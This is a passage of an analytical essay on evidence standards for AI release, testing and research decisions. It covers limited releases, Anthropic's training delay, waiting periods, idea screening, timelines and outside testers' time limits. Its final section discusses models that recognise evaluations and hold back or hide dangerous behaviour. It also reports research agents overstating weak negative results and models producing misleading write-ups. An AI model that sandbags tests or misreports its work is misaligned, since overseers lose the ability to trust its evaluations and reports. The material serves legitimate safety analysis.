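The company might also release the model to a small group of customers while the slow test runs. Whether this helps depends on who is in the group. If a tenth of the customers brought in a tenth of the revenue and a tenth of the risk, the expected loss would lie between those of a full release and no release, so one of those two options would be at least as good as the small release.

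A limited release is more useful when the company can choose customers who account for much of the benefit but little of the harm. Suppose a group of vetted businesses would provide 40 percent of the benefit of a full release, with 5 percent of the harm and 10 percent of any extra cost of withdrawal. The table shows the expected loss from each plan during and after the eight weeks of the slow test, at a weekly holding cost of 0.10.

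| Plan while the slow test runs | Withdrawal avoids 85% of harm | The same, with an extra withdrawal cost of 5 | Withdrawal avoids 30% of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | 0.75 | 1.14 | 2.36 |
| Release to the vetted group | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Release to nobody | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

The limited release is slightly worse than a full one in the most favourable case and much better in the other two. Its loss varies little across the columns, which helps a company that does not know how quickly a dangerous model would do harm. However, these figures assume that the vetted group brings only 5 percent of the danger. If it brought 30 percent, the loss in the last column would rise to 1.40, and the company should release the model to nobody.

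A limited release also produces evidence, because customers use a model in ways that testers did not think of. But carefully chosen customers are a poor guide to how everyone else will behave, and vetting keeps out the people most likely to misuse a model. AI Futures Project guesses that a limited release to outside partners misses most of the benefits of a public one, which include learning what a model can do and making society more aware of it.

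### Anthropic's delay before training

In November 2026 Anthropic put off an earlier step, the start of its next model's pretraining (the first stage of training), by at least six weeks, until January. It had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time, and the delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage on the delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies have to slow down enough to get through the present stage safely.

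Neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading US developers usually trail one another by a few months at most, and their lead over Chinese developers is rarely more than six to 12 months.

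The argument from irreversibility fits the security half of this decision well, because there are no weights to steal before training and Anthropic could not recover them after a theft. The delay also differs from the eight-week wait in the running example, because Anthropic is using the time mainly to improve its protections and only partly to learn. Those improvements can justify the delay even if Anthropic learns nothing. The information has value only if Anthropic might act on it, which is why the promise to extend the delay matters. Outsiders could check that promise more easily if Anthropic published the standard that the new model's training has to meet.

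Some readers doubted that the delay would set Anthropic back much. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that after such a public statement, an employee would probably expose a pause that was only for show.

In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of AI Futures Project used the group's model of AI progress to estimate how much the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. The median estimate was only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research goes on during the six weeks, so most progress continues without the new model.

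The delay can still be useful despite this estimate, depending on its aim. It gives Anthropic's security staff six more weeks to put protections in place before the weights exist, whatever happens elsewhere in the company. But delaying one training run gives society very little extra time before dangerous capabilities appear.

### Fixed waiting periods

Anthropic chose its own delay and can choose when to end it. In November 2026, annawang proposed that a legislature should set a minimum period instead. A company would have to file a hash (a short fingerprint of the exact weights) of each new model version with an auditor, then wait a set number of days before using that version internally for anything except safety testing. The period might start at 10 days and rise to as many as 90, partly because more capable models have problems that take longer to find, such as those that appear only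 in long tasks, in models with memory or in large groups of agents.

The rule would apply to a family of models once any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Models below a minimum level of capability would be exempt, and a company that wrongly claimed an exemption would pay a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one named version for a specific purpose, such as countering a model that was already causing damage.

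Lifland quotes a similar proposal from Amodei. For the first 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models' capabilities, and an agency could extend this period. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day version on each of its models that "advances the frontier".

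A fixed waiting period is less efficient than Wald's test because it is too long for a model whose safety or danger is obvious within days, and too short for one with problems that take months to emerge. But Wald's test assumes that the evaluator wants the right answer. A company under commercial pressure may stop testing as soon as the results allow it to go ahead, or may design tests that finish quickly. A fixed period removes the reward for finishing early, and an outsider can check that the company waited by comparing two dates.

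The length of a postponement determines which tests are possible. In the running example, the company can run about 13 of its expert sessions in 14 days. That is enough to flag a dangerous model, which can take as few as three sessions, but not to clear a safe one, which takes at least 16. A two-week postponement would therefore be useful for a quick test. The full slow test takes 56 days, so it would fit within a postponement of 60 to 90 days.

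Most published analysis of waiting periods is about how much they would slow AI development, which is a separate purpose from testing. A wait applied to every new model would delay research because each model would start helping to build its successor later. The estimates below all come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses it to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI), and Lifland uses it to estimate the delay to two earlier milestones.

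| Milestone | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks later | About 2 months later (60 to 90 days) |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks later | 3.5 to 5 months later (60 to 90 days) |
| Superintelligence | 37 days later | 126 days later (60 days) |

Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is limited because researchers carry on with the best model that has already completed its wait, which is only slightly behind. They note that Amodei had earlier hoped for an extra year or two. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day promise wholly inadequate and wants development to stop. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge that limiting the share of computing power spent on capabilities research would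 work about as well as such waits, or slightly better. Ideally, they would combine the two.

These forecasts of the pace of progress come from a single model and have wide uncertainty. A wait that barely slows development could still be long enough for a test that changes a decision. Its small effect on progress would disappoint people who want a slowdown, but would make the wait easier to justify as time for testing.

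### When only the public release waits

Both proposals cover internal use, but many real delays have covered only public release. AI Futures Project argued in mid-2026 that delaying only public release may raise the risk of an AI takeover or of extreme concentration of power. Such a delay widens the gap between what the company has and what others can study, and it deprives outsiders of tools that could help with safety research or with coordination between people. The group tentatively advises delaying public release only if the company also slows down development and internal use.

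In the running example, a flag from the quick test raises the chance of danger to 11 percent. If staff will keep using the model whether or not the company releases it publicly, holding back the release prevents only the harm from outside use. Once internal use accounts for more than about 60 percent of the harm, the threshold for holding back the release rises above 11 percent, so the flag no longer justifies a hold. The sensible response would then be to examine internal use.

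AI Futures Project gives several considerations against its own view, the most direct being that delaying a release probably reduces misuse in the short term. Over one to five years the effect is unclear, because gradual releases teach people about the risks and give more defenders time to prepare. The effect may also differ between threats. Attackers probably have a greater advantage in biology than in cybersecurity, but developers can also train a model to refuse dangerous biology requests with less harm to defenders.

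A company could try to keep its public models permanently behind its internal ones, to give defenders a head start. AI Futures Project thinks this might be the best protection against misuse, but it would be expensive and would take discipline. If the company later released a much stronger model all at once, society would be less prepared for it than if the improvements had come in smaller steps.

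Another objection is that public release speeds up AI research elsewhere. Rivals can use a released model in their research or train their own models on its outputs, which shortens the time until more dangerous systems and reduces the leader's advantage. AI Futures Project considers this plausibly the biggest drawback of release, but guesses that the benefits are larger. Safeguards that stop outsiders from using a model for frontier AI research could reduce the problem. AI Futures Project also accepts that delaying release might be a step towards delaying internal use, and so could do good even if its direct effect is bad. It argues that people who support delay for that reason should admit this, at least to themselves.

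When a model is nearly able to automate AI research, the group would prefer that the company release it publicly before using it for that research. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026) proposes making this order a rule, so that no company could use a model to build its successor until the public had been using it for at least 90 days. Companies could still take time to build safeguards before release, and the public model could refuse to do frontier research. Patel argues that if a developer cannot trust a model with the public, trusting it to design the next model is even less safe, because monitors that cannot catch a user getting help with a weapon are unlikely to catch sabotage inside a data centre.

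That inference is strong for general weaknesses in monitoring and alignment, but weaker for misuse. A model that reliably follows its developer's instructions could be safe with a few hundred vetted employees but dangerous with millions of strangers, some of whom want to build weapons. In that case the company has a good reason to hold back the public release while internal use continues. A company that relies on this reason should be able to name the harm it is worried about, and should test for it separately from sabotage.

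Anthropic's measures fall between the two positions. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep up. It has also slowed development, through the delay to pretraining and the 14-day wait, which is the combination that AI Futures Project asks for. But if Lifland's estimates are right, the delay and the wait slow development by weeks at most, so a release pause lasting months would still widen the gap between what Anthropic has and what the public can examine.

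## Evidence for choosing research directions

Evidence that is far too weak for a release decision can be good enough for choosing what to study next. A company deciding on a release has one model to judge, and releasing a dangerous one may do irreversible harm. A research group usually has more ideas than it can pursue. Trying one takes only weeks, and the group can drop it if it fails. If a false positive made a bad idea look good, the next study will probably reveal the mistake.

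### Screening many ideas

Suppose a group has 100 researcher-weeks and a long list of ideas for making AI models safer, and 5 percent of the ideas are good. Studying an idea takes ten researcher-weeks and detects 95 percent of good ideas. The group has time to study ten ideas, so on average it finds about 0.48 good ones (10 × 0.05 × 0.95).

The group could instead screen every idea for one week and study only those that pass, which is staged testing applied to a list of ideas. Suppose the screen passes 70 percent of good ideas and 20 percent of bad ones. Then 0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 22.5 percent, of all ideas pass. Each idea takes 1 + 0.225 × 10, or 3.25, weeks on average, so the group can cover about 31 ideas. It finds 30.8 × 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.95, or 1.02, good ones, more than twice as many as before.

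The screen is useful when the list of ideas is long, even though its error rates would look poor in a scientific review. It drops 30 percent of good ideas, but others on the list take their place. Of the ideas it passes, 84 percent are bad, but the ten-week study catches most of these. Screening also makes the final results more trustworthy. If the ten-week study gives a false positive for 5 percent of bad ideas, and the two stages make their errors independently, screening cuts the share of positive findings that are false from half to 22 percent.

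Let *g* be the share of ideas that are good, *α* and *β* the screen's false alarm and miss rates, *k* the cost of a screen and *K* the cost of a study. Screening finds more good ideas per week than studying ideas directly if

$$(1-\alpha-\beta)(1-g)>\frac{k}{K}$$

In the example, the left side is 0.475 and the right side is 0.1. Any one-week screen would be worth running here if its two error rates added up to less than about 89 percent. If 80 percent of the ideas were good, the two sides would be equal, so the screen would no longer help.

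| Screen | Good ideas passed | Bad ideas passed | Ideas covered | Good ideas found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 10 | 0.48 |
| Original | 70% | 20% | 31 | 1.02 |
| Stricter | 50% | 5% | 58 | 1.38 |
| Near chance | 55% | 45% | 18 | 0.47 |
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 17 | 0.40 |

The stricter screen does best, although it drops half of the good ideas. For a company testing one model, a first stage with few misses was better because missing a dangerous model had such serious consequences. Here, missing a good idea only means losing the chance to study it, while each false alarm takes up ten weeks of follow-up study. If the follow-up took two weeks, the original screen would find 2.29 good ideas and the stricter one 2.07.

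Medical researchers have also argued for low standards early on. Kimmelman, Mogil and Dirnagl (2014), in *Distinguishing between Exploratory and Confirmatory Preclinical Research Will Improve Translation*, separate exploratory studies, which narrow down a huge number of possible treatments, from confirmatory ones, which decide whether a treatment is ready for human trials. They argue that large samples can be counterproductive in exploratory studies, which should catch every treatment that might be useful and leave confirmatory studies to exclude those that will fail. Judging by the table, this advice seems to work best when the list of candidates is short and follow-up takes few resources. Kimmelman and colleagues add that when good candidates are rare, most early positives will be false even if the studies are excellent, so a high failure rate later on does not prove that the early work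 was careless.

AI systems that propose research ideas make the list longer. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that AI agents raise for science funders. If longer lists contain a smaller share of good ideas, screening becomes more useful. If 1 percent of ideas are good instead of 5 percent, 100 weeks yield 0.22 good ideas with the original screen and 0.10 without it.

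### Screens that barely beat chance

The quickest way to screen research ideas is to ask experts. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed language-processing researchers 45 pairs of ideas from published papers and asked which idea in each pair had performed better. The researchers worked in panels of five that spent a combined 45 minutes or so on each pair, and their majority vote was right 48.9 percent of the time. With only 45 pairs, a panel with a true accuracy of 60 percent would do this badly about 9 percent of the time. Even so, a group that relies on a quick vote has no good reason to assume the vote is informative.

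Wen and colleagues trained a language model on the outcomes of earlier ideas. It was right on 64.4 percent of the same pairs and on 77 percent of a larger set. Without such training, the best models of the time did no better than chance. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports 77.1 percent accuracy for a much smaller model trained in a similar way.

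Newer models can do some of this without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose 288 changes to machine-learning programs. They then ran the changes and compared the results with the predictions of five models. In 82 percent of cases, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in outcomes. Under a simple statistical model, the idea it ranked highest would give about 70 percent of the gain from the best idea on the list. Bansal and colleagues conclude that such predictions can help decide which experiments to run first but cannot replace the experiments.

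The 82 percent figure may not carry over to safety research. The programs came from past data-science competitions with a clear score, and half of the changes that models proposed were meant to make that score worse. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. A group that wants to use a model to screen ideas should first test it on ideas from its own field whose outcomes are known.

Drug development shows how much a screen's validity matters. Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, ask why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though laboratories became far faster at making and testing compounds. In their model, each candidate has a score on the screen and a true outcome in patients. When successes are rare, a change of 0.1 in the correlation between the two can offset a tenfold or even hundredfold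 change in the number of candidates screened. They suggest that the best screens fell out of use once they had led to effective treatments, leaving researchers with diseases for which only worse screens exist.

A larger sample makes a screen's results more consistent, but it cannot fix a screen that measures the wrong thing. If a safety method's success on a small AI model is a poor predictor of its success on a large one, running the small test 100 times will not help. A group can safely run fewer trials, but it should be much more careful about replacing the outcome it cares about with a convenient substitute.

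Long follow-up can also cancel the advantage of screening. The example assumes that each idea that passes leads only to a ten-week study. If a pass instead led the group to hire people and start a larger project, and that commitment exceeded about 27 weeks, screening would find fewer good ideas than running ten-week studies without screening.

### Ideas dropped by mistake

The follow-up study corrects the screen's false alarms, but no later step corrects its misses. A rejected idea in the example still has a 1.9 percent chance of being good. Screening rejected ideas a second time would yield 0.42 good ones per 100 weeks, less than half the rate for new ideas. Each group can therefore reasonably move on, but if every group does so, a good idea that fails one weak test may go unstudied for years.

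This matters little if the lost ideas are like the ones that survive, but the most valuable ideas may be the hardest to recognise in a week. Suppose one good idea in ten is exceptional, and the original screen passes only 10 percent of those because they need longer to show results. The screen still finds about twice as many ordinary good ideas as direct study does, but less than a third as many exceptional ones. Direct study is then better if an exceptional idea is worth more than about 15 ordinary ones. Missing ordinary good ideas also matters when the list is short. A group with only ten ideas could study them all, and dropping those that fail the screen would reduce the number of good ideas it expects to find from 0.48 to 0.33.

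AI research agents have recently made this mistake. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days, $3,000 of model use and computing time for experiments. The agents began with their most ambitious hypotheses, tested them on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them within ten hours. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The agents tried their best ideas first and rejected them too easily, so they ended up pursuing their weakest ones.

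Both agents could have run better tests, since both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also presented the negative results of these weak tests as findings. One of the human authors objected that the agents had turned a few failed attempts to find a signal into a claim that no such signal exists. A weak test can justify moving on to another idea, but the abandoned idea should be recorded as "not pursued", along with the size of the test, so that others do not assume it was refuted.

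*Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* describes Eve, a robot that chooses which compounds to test. The paper's economic model starts with the savings from leaving compounds untested, then subtracts the value of missed hits and the cost of the robot's learning cycles. A research funder could also account for misses by setting aside part of its budget for full studies of a few ideas that failed the screen. These studies would show how often the screen rejects good ideas, which the funder cannot learn from the ideas that passed.

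### When others build on a result

Lewandowsky and Oberauer (2020), in *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, simulated a community that runs 100 experiments, of which about 9 percent could reveal a real effect. In one version, researchers repeat every significant result before publishing it. In the other, they publish at once, and the community repeats only the results that attract interest. Both versions find about the same number of real and interesting effects, but the first takes about ten more experiments, and up to 40 percent more when a good theory guides the research. The extra experiments are wasted effort because most results interest few people.

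The simulation assumes that someone checks the interesting results. In *Extraordinary claims, extraordinary evidence?*, the psychologist Richard Shiffrin defends this assumption, arguing that researchers ignore most weak findings and follow up the important ones. E.-J. Wagenmakers replies that false findings can become so common that nobody can tell which are worth following up. Wagenmakers' example is behavioural priming, the idea that subtle cues unconsciously change what people do later. Psychologists built a whole literature on this idea, and it did not replicate. *Replication marketplaces would help science to become more self-correcting* supports Wagenmakers' concern, reporting that replications are very rare, at least in the behavioural sciences.

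A low standard is therefore safe only while little work depends on the result. In the screening example, an idea that has passed only the one-week screen has a 16 percent chance of being good. If other teams build on it without checking, 84 percent of their work will be wasted on average. A ten-week study is worthwhile if those teams plan to spend more than about 12 weeks in total. An idea that has also passed the ten-week study has a 78 percent chance of being good, so a second, independent study is worthwhile only if they plan to spend more than about 45 weeks. This calculation ignores errors in the extra study and any delay to good ideas, but it shows how the standard should rise with the amount of work that depends on a result.

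Kimmelman and colleagues want researchers to label each study in advance as exploratory or confirmatory, and want anyone planning a human trial to run or cite a confirmatory study first. *Strengthening translational preclinical research through confirmatory multi-laboratory studies* also treats such a study as a decisive step before trials. The same labels would suit AI safety research, where another team may adopt a method within days of seeing a promising first result.

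### What better timelines are worth to a funder

The choice of research direction also depends on how much time is left before artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Many people who fund AI safety work want better forecasts of when AGI will arrive. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) estimates how much such forecasts would improve a funder's decisions.

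The estimate extends a model from *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022). The model calculates the yearly spending that gives the best chance of AGI going well, with a discount for later dates. Spending early forgoes investment returns, but waiting risks AGI arriving before the money is spent. Cook and Corlouer tentatively concluded that funders should together spend at least 5 percent of their capital a year, when they were spending at most 3 percent.

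Cook considers a funder who is unsure whether timelines are short, with a median date of 2027, or medium, with a median of 2039. The gain from changing one's mind compares two spending schedules, both judged by the new beliefs:

$$\text{gain}=\frac{U(\text{schedule for new beliefs}\mid\text{new beliefs})}{U(\text{schedule for old beliefs}\mid\text{new beliefs})}-1$$

Here *U* is the discounted chance of success. A funder who moves from near certainty in medium timelines to near certainty in short ones increases *U* by 40 percent, while one who moves in the opposite direction increases it by 20 percent. These are Cook's headline figures, but Cook later writes in the post that the largest gains go to people who start out highly confident in short timelines, so the difference between the two directions is uncertain.

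The gains depend on how much the funder's probability of short timelines changes. If it changes by less than ten percentage points, the gain is close to zero, and even a move from 40 to 60 percent changes the best schedule very little. The gains are largest when making AGI go well is hard and smallest when it is easy, because a poor schedule can still succeed if the problem is easy.

The value of a forecasting study differs from both percentages because the funder does not know beforehand what the study will find. A funder who is 95 percent sure of medium timelines should expect even a perfect forecast to overturn that belief only 5 percent of the time. The expected gain is then about 5 percent of 40 percent, or 2 percent, and less if success is harder under short timelines. Forecasting work is worth much more to an overconfident funder, who is also less likely to pay for it.

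Forecasting also takes time away from other work. Cook adds a toy model, described in the post as highly flawed, of someone who stops other work to think about timelines. In a simple version, five years remain and the thinking makes all later work 40 percent more productive. The thinking then increases total output only if it takes less than about 17 months.

### Which deadline applies to slow research

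Some safety research, such as agent foundations, might take people decades. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. If AI takes over most research within a few years, such a project seems certain to finish too late. Under the constant-chance assumption for unknown deadlines, with a median of three years, a ten-year project keeps only about 10 percent of its value.

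Vladimir_Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that long-horizon projects need not finish in time, because future AIs could continue them. People can direct AI towards a line of research more effectively if they already understand it fairly well. Without the unfinished work, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about what to pursue. On this view, the deadline is when AI can take over the research, and by then the project needs to have made its questions and promising approaches clear.

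In a reply, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie accepts that a half-finished paper is probably better than nothing but thinks short timelines still make long projects less useful, probably by a factor of ten. Segerie's main objection is that distant theory takes time away from monitoring existing models, making them safer or improving policy. Segerie also doubts that agent foundations is heading in the right direction, and if it isn't, passing it on could entrench bad ideas. Segerie adds that researchers already committed to long projects have a motive to believe Vladimir_Nesov's argument, which is a reason to check it carefully but does not show that it is wrong.

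Other readers asked whether anyone would use AI to continue the work. One commenter on *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* warned that AI companies' leaders would have to take an agenda seriously before devoting computing power to it. Another answered that outside researchers could use public models instead. That answer is weaker if companies keep their best models for internal use, as some now do, or if they have far more computing power for research than anyone else.

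Recent tests give mixed evidence on whether AI could do the work. Kirgis and colleagues' agents completed all the engineering and proposed hypotheses close to the human authors' first ideas, but those authors clearly rejected both of the agents' papers. A second AI system, tested on one of the questions, failed in similar ways. Clear instructions from people might help with poor choices of direction, but the agents also ignored some explicit instructions and did not recover well from dead ends.

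Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested something closer to a handover by asking models to invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper. Two models that had not seen the paper achieved at most 15 percent of its improvement, and their write-ups were misleading enough that people had to check every result. Models that had memorised the paper, or were given its text, still did not match its score. One of them, Claude Fable 5.1, began to implement the right method but abandoned it after several negative experiments. An unfinished agenda gives much less instruction than a published paper, so the handover would not have worked well with these models.

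Both studies are small, and Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast. Neither study tested mathematical theory, which is closer to agent foundations than training experiments are. The argument depends on how good AI researchers will be when the handover comes, and these results are only a starting point for estimating that.

Splitting the value of unfinished work into parts makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose the ten-year project has a 10 percent chance of finishing in time. If it doesn't finish, there is a 60 percent chance that AI can continue it and a 50 percent chance that someone will have AI do so. If AI does continue it, the human start accounts for 20 percent of the final value, because AI would have worked out the rest anyway. The project then keeps 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2, or about 15 percent, of its value. If the last three figures are a more hopeful 90, 80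 and 50 percent, it keeps 42 percent. Segerie's factor of ten would leave 10 percent, the same as if the unfinished work were worth nothing.

Researchers can improve these odds by producing useful results along the way. With a median deadline of three years, a four-year project that delivers everything at the end keeps, on average, 40 percent of its value. A project that delivers half of its value after one year and the rest at the end keeps 60 percent. Some commenters suggest starting with ways to check whether an approach works and leaving heavy engineering until AI can do it cheaply.

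A slow project may also pay off if AGI arrives later than expected. Some people would ignore that case and concentrate on short timelines, where fewer people are prepared and the risk of an AI takeover is probably higher. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) examines whether work has more leverage if timelines are short, using scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Leverage is a strategy's expected impact if a given scenario comes true. For work to prevent an AI takeover, it is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of a future without a takeover.

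Forethought estimates that a future without takeover would be worth 30 to 50 percent more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because the sudden transition in the 2027 scenario makes extreme concentration of power more likely. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario is therefore worth as much as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 one. Experienced researchers who can start immediately may well achieve that larger cut, so Forethought advises them to focus on short timelines. Funders have more reason to focus on 2035, because money can grow and new organisations need time to put it to use. For work on improving the future if no takeover happens, Forethought tentatively favours 2045.

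These conclusions leave out the probability of each scenario, which also matters to the decision. Suppose a researcher gives the 2027 scenario a 30 percent chance and the 2035 scenario a 50 percent chance. The researcher could reduce risk by 1.5 times as much in the 2027 scenario, but the future is worth 1.4 times as much in the 2035 scenario. Weighting by probability gives 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 for 2027 and 0.5 × 1.4 = 0.70 for 2035. The researcher should therefore work on the assumption that the 2035 scenario will happen, even though leverage is slightly higher in the 2027 scenario.

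The 30 to 50 percent range comes from the guesses of two researchers who disagree widely on the inputs. One puts the chance that people with good enough values will have power in the 2027 scenario at 57 percent, and the other puts it at 16 percent. Forethought warns that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made the short-timeline future look the most valuable.

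## Evidence for training and release decisions

A company about to release a model often has no time for a second study, unlike a research group trying out ideas. In the running example, the release date was three weeks away, and outside testers of real models have usually had less time.

### How long outside testers have had

The table shows some of the testing periods that developers and testers have published, taken from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model collected much of the data and miclchen checked only some entries, so some figures may be wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government research body, and SecureBio is a non-profit that works on biosecurity.

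| Model | Released | Tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Under a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
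| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Later disclosures are sparse. When METR (2026) assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it listed the kinds of access it had received but not how long the access lasted.

In July 2026 some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time to test models than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Published testing periods do not show a steady decline. METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024, then three weeks with GPT-5 almost a year later. But many companies do not publish how long testers had, so the testers may be right.

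Under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, an evaluation period of at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. Of the cases in the table, only GPT-5 comes close. METR received the first version of the model on 10 July 2025, 20 business days before the release, and spent three weeks on the evaluation. UK AISI had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which is 15 percent of the 20 days.

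Even these figures can overstate the useful time. METR published a log of its two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It received one version of the model on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second version was final. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected its results and that it should ideally rerun the tests. Almost all the results in its report date from after that notice, and it sent OpenAI a preliminary version of the report only two days after the notice.

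Usage limits can restrict testing as much as deadlines do. According to Axios, testers often share a single connection to the model and soon reach its usage cap, so they cannot run large evaluations in the time they have. Some tests are also expensive to build. For a hard cybersecurity test, one evaluator wanted to use serious, unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

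Longer testing also has drawbacks. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that testers can find obvious weaknesses with basic prompting in a short period, while a longer one lets them design, adapt and debug their methods. Longer access requires more supervision from the company and may delay the release. If testers instead start 20 business days before a fixed release date, the company may change the model so much in the meantime that their results describe a different version.

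### Errors that more time removes

Extra time is most useful when the main problem is too few test runs. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *r* of runs, the chance that *n* runs all look clean is

$$(1-r)^n$$

If a model fails at rate *r*, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs falls below 5 percent only when *r* is above roughly 3/*n*. At the usual 95 percent standard, a hundred clean runs therefore rule out only failure rates above about 3 percent.

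METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ten times on each of three scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, leak secrets or let a person die, and it never did. Ten clean runs in a scenario are compatible with a rate as high as 26 percent, and METR drew no confident conclusions from such a small sample. With a few hundred clean runs per scenario, it could have ruled out rates above 1 percent. A rate of one in 10,000 would still mean 100 incidents a day if customers gave a model a million tasks a day, and testers would need about 30,000 clean runs to rule it out.

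Testers can also underestimate a model because their prompts, tools or grading are poor. These flaws bias scores downward, but careful work can remove the bias. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) collects examples from records of what agents did during tests. In some tests, errors in using tools accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. A scoring bug in one of METR's task sets led to a 16 percent underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In an airline customer-service test, faulty and ambiguous tasks led testers to underestimate by nearly 50 percent how often the best agents could succeed five times out of five.

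Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading these records costs far less than running more evaluations. A team with only a week should probably read the records of its first runs before paying for more, because a faulty tool will spoil the later runs too.

A noisy result can still be good enough if every plausible value leads to the same decision. METR wanted to know whether another six months of development at OpenAI could produce a model able to speed up AI research tenfold, or to survive independently of people. It estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max completes half of software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 42 minutes, a measure called the model's time horizon. The range was 75 minutes to almost six hours, and leaving out seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes. Even a pessimistic projection reached only about 13 and a half hours by April 2026, and METR considered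 anything below 20 hours too short for either danger. More runs would have narrowed the range but would probably not have changed METR's conclusion about further development.

### Errors that more time may leave in place

Suppose a model can carry out a dangerous task in 30 percent of attempts but holds back during tests and succeeds in only 10 percent. Chance typically moves the score by about 6 percentage points with 25 runs and by 0.6 points with 2,500. Holding back lowers the expected score by 20 points in both cases, so a hundred times as many runs would reduce the typical total error only from about 21 points to 20.

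A model might hold back because it recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In 96 percent of runs in one UK AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The result comes from UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), as reported in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article.

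That figure measures how often the model raised the question, not how often the answer changed its behaviour. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 comes closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. In 43 percent of transcripts, signals inside the model connected its awareness of a test to a choice it made, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed the model's behaviour.

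A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better because it expects its developer to correct bad behaviour, or worse because it assumes that nobody can get hurt. If it suspects a test just as often in ordinary use, its test results may still be a fair guide to its behaviour there.

In the running example, the worst case is a dangerous model that recognises the test and behaves safely. Let *h* be the share of dangerous models that do this and *β* the miss rate for the others. The overall miss rate is then

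$$h+(1-h)\beta$$

More runs can reduce *β* but not *h*. The table shows the effect on the slow test, which otherwise misses 2 percent of dangerous models and flags 5 percent of safe ones.

| Dangerous models that hide during tests | Chance of danger after a clean result | Chance of danger after a flag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07% | 38% |
| 10% | 0.4% | 35% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 23% |
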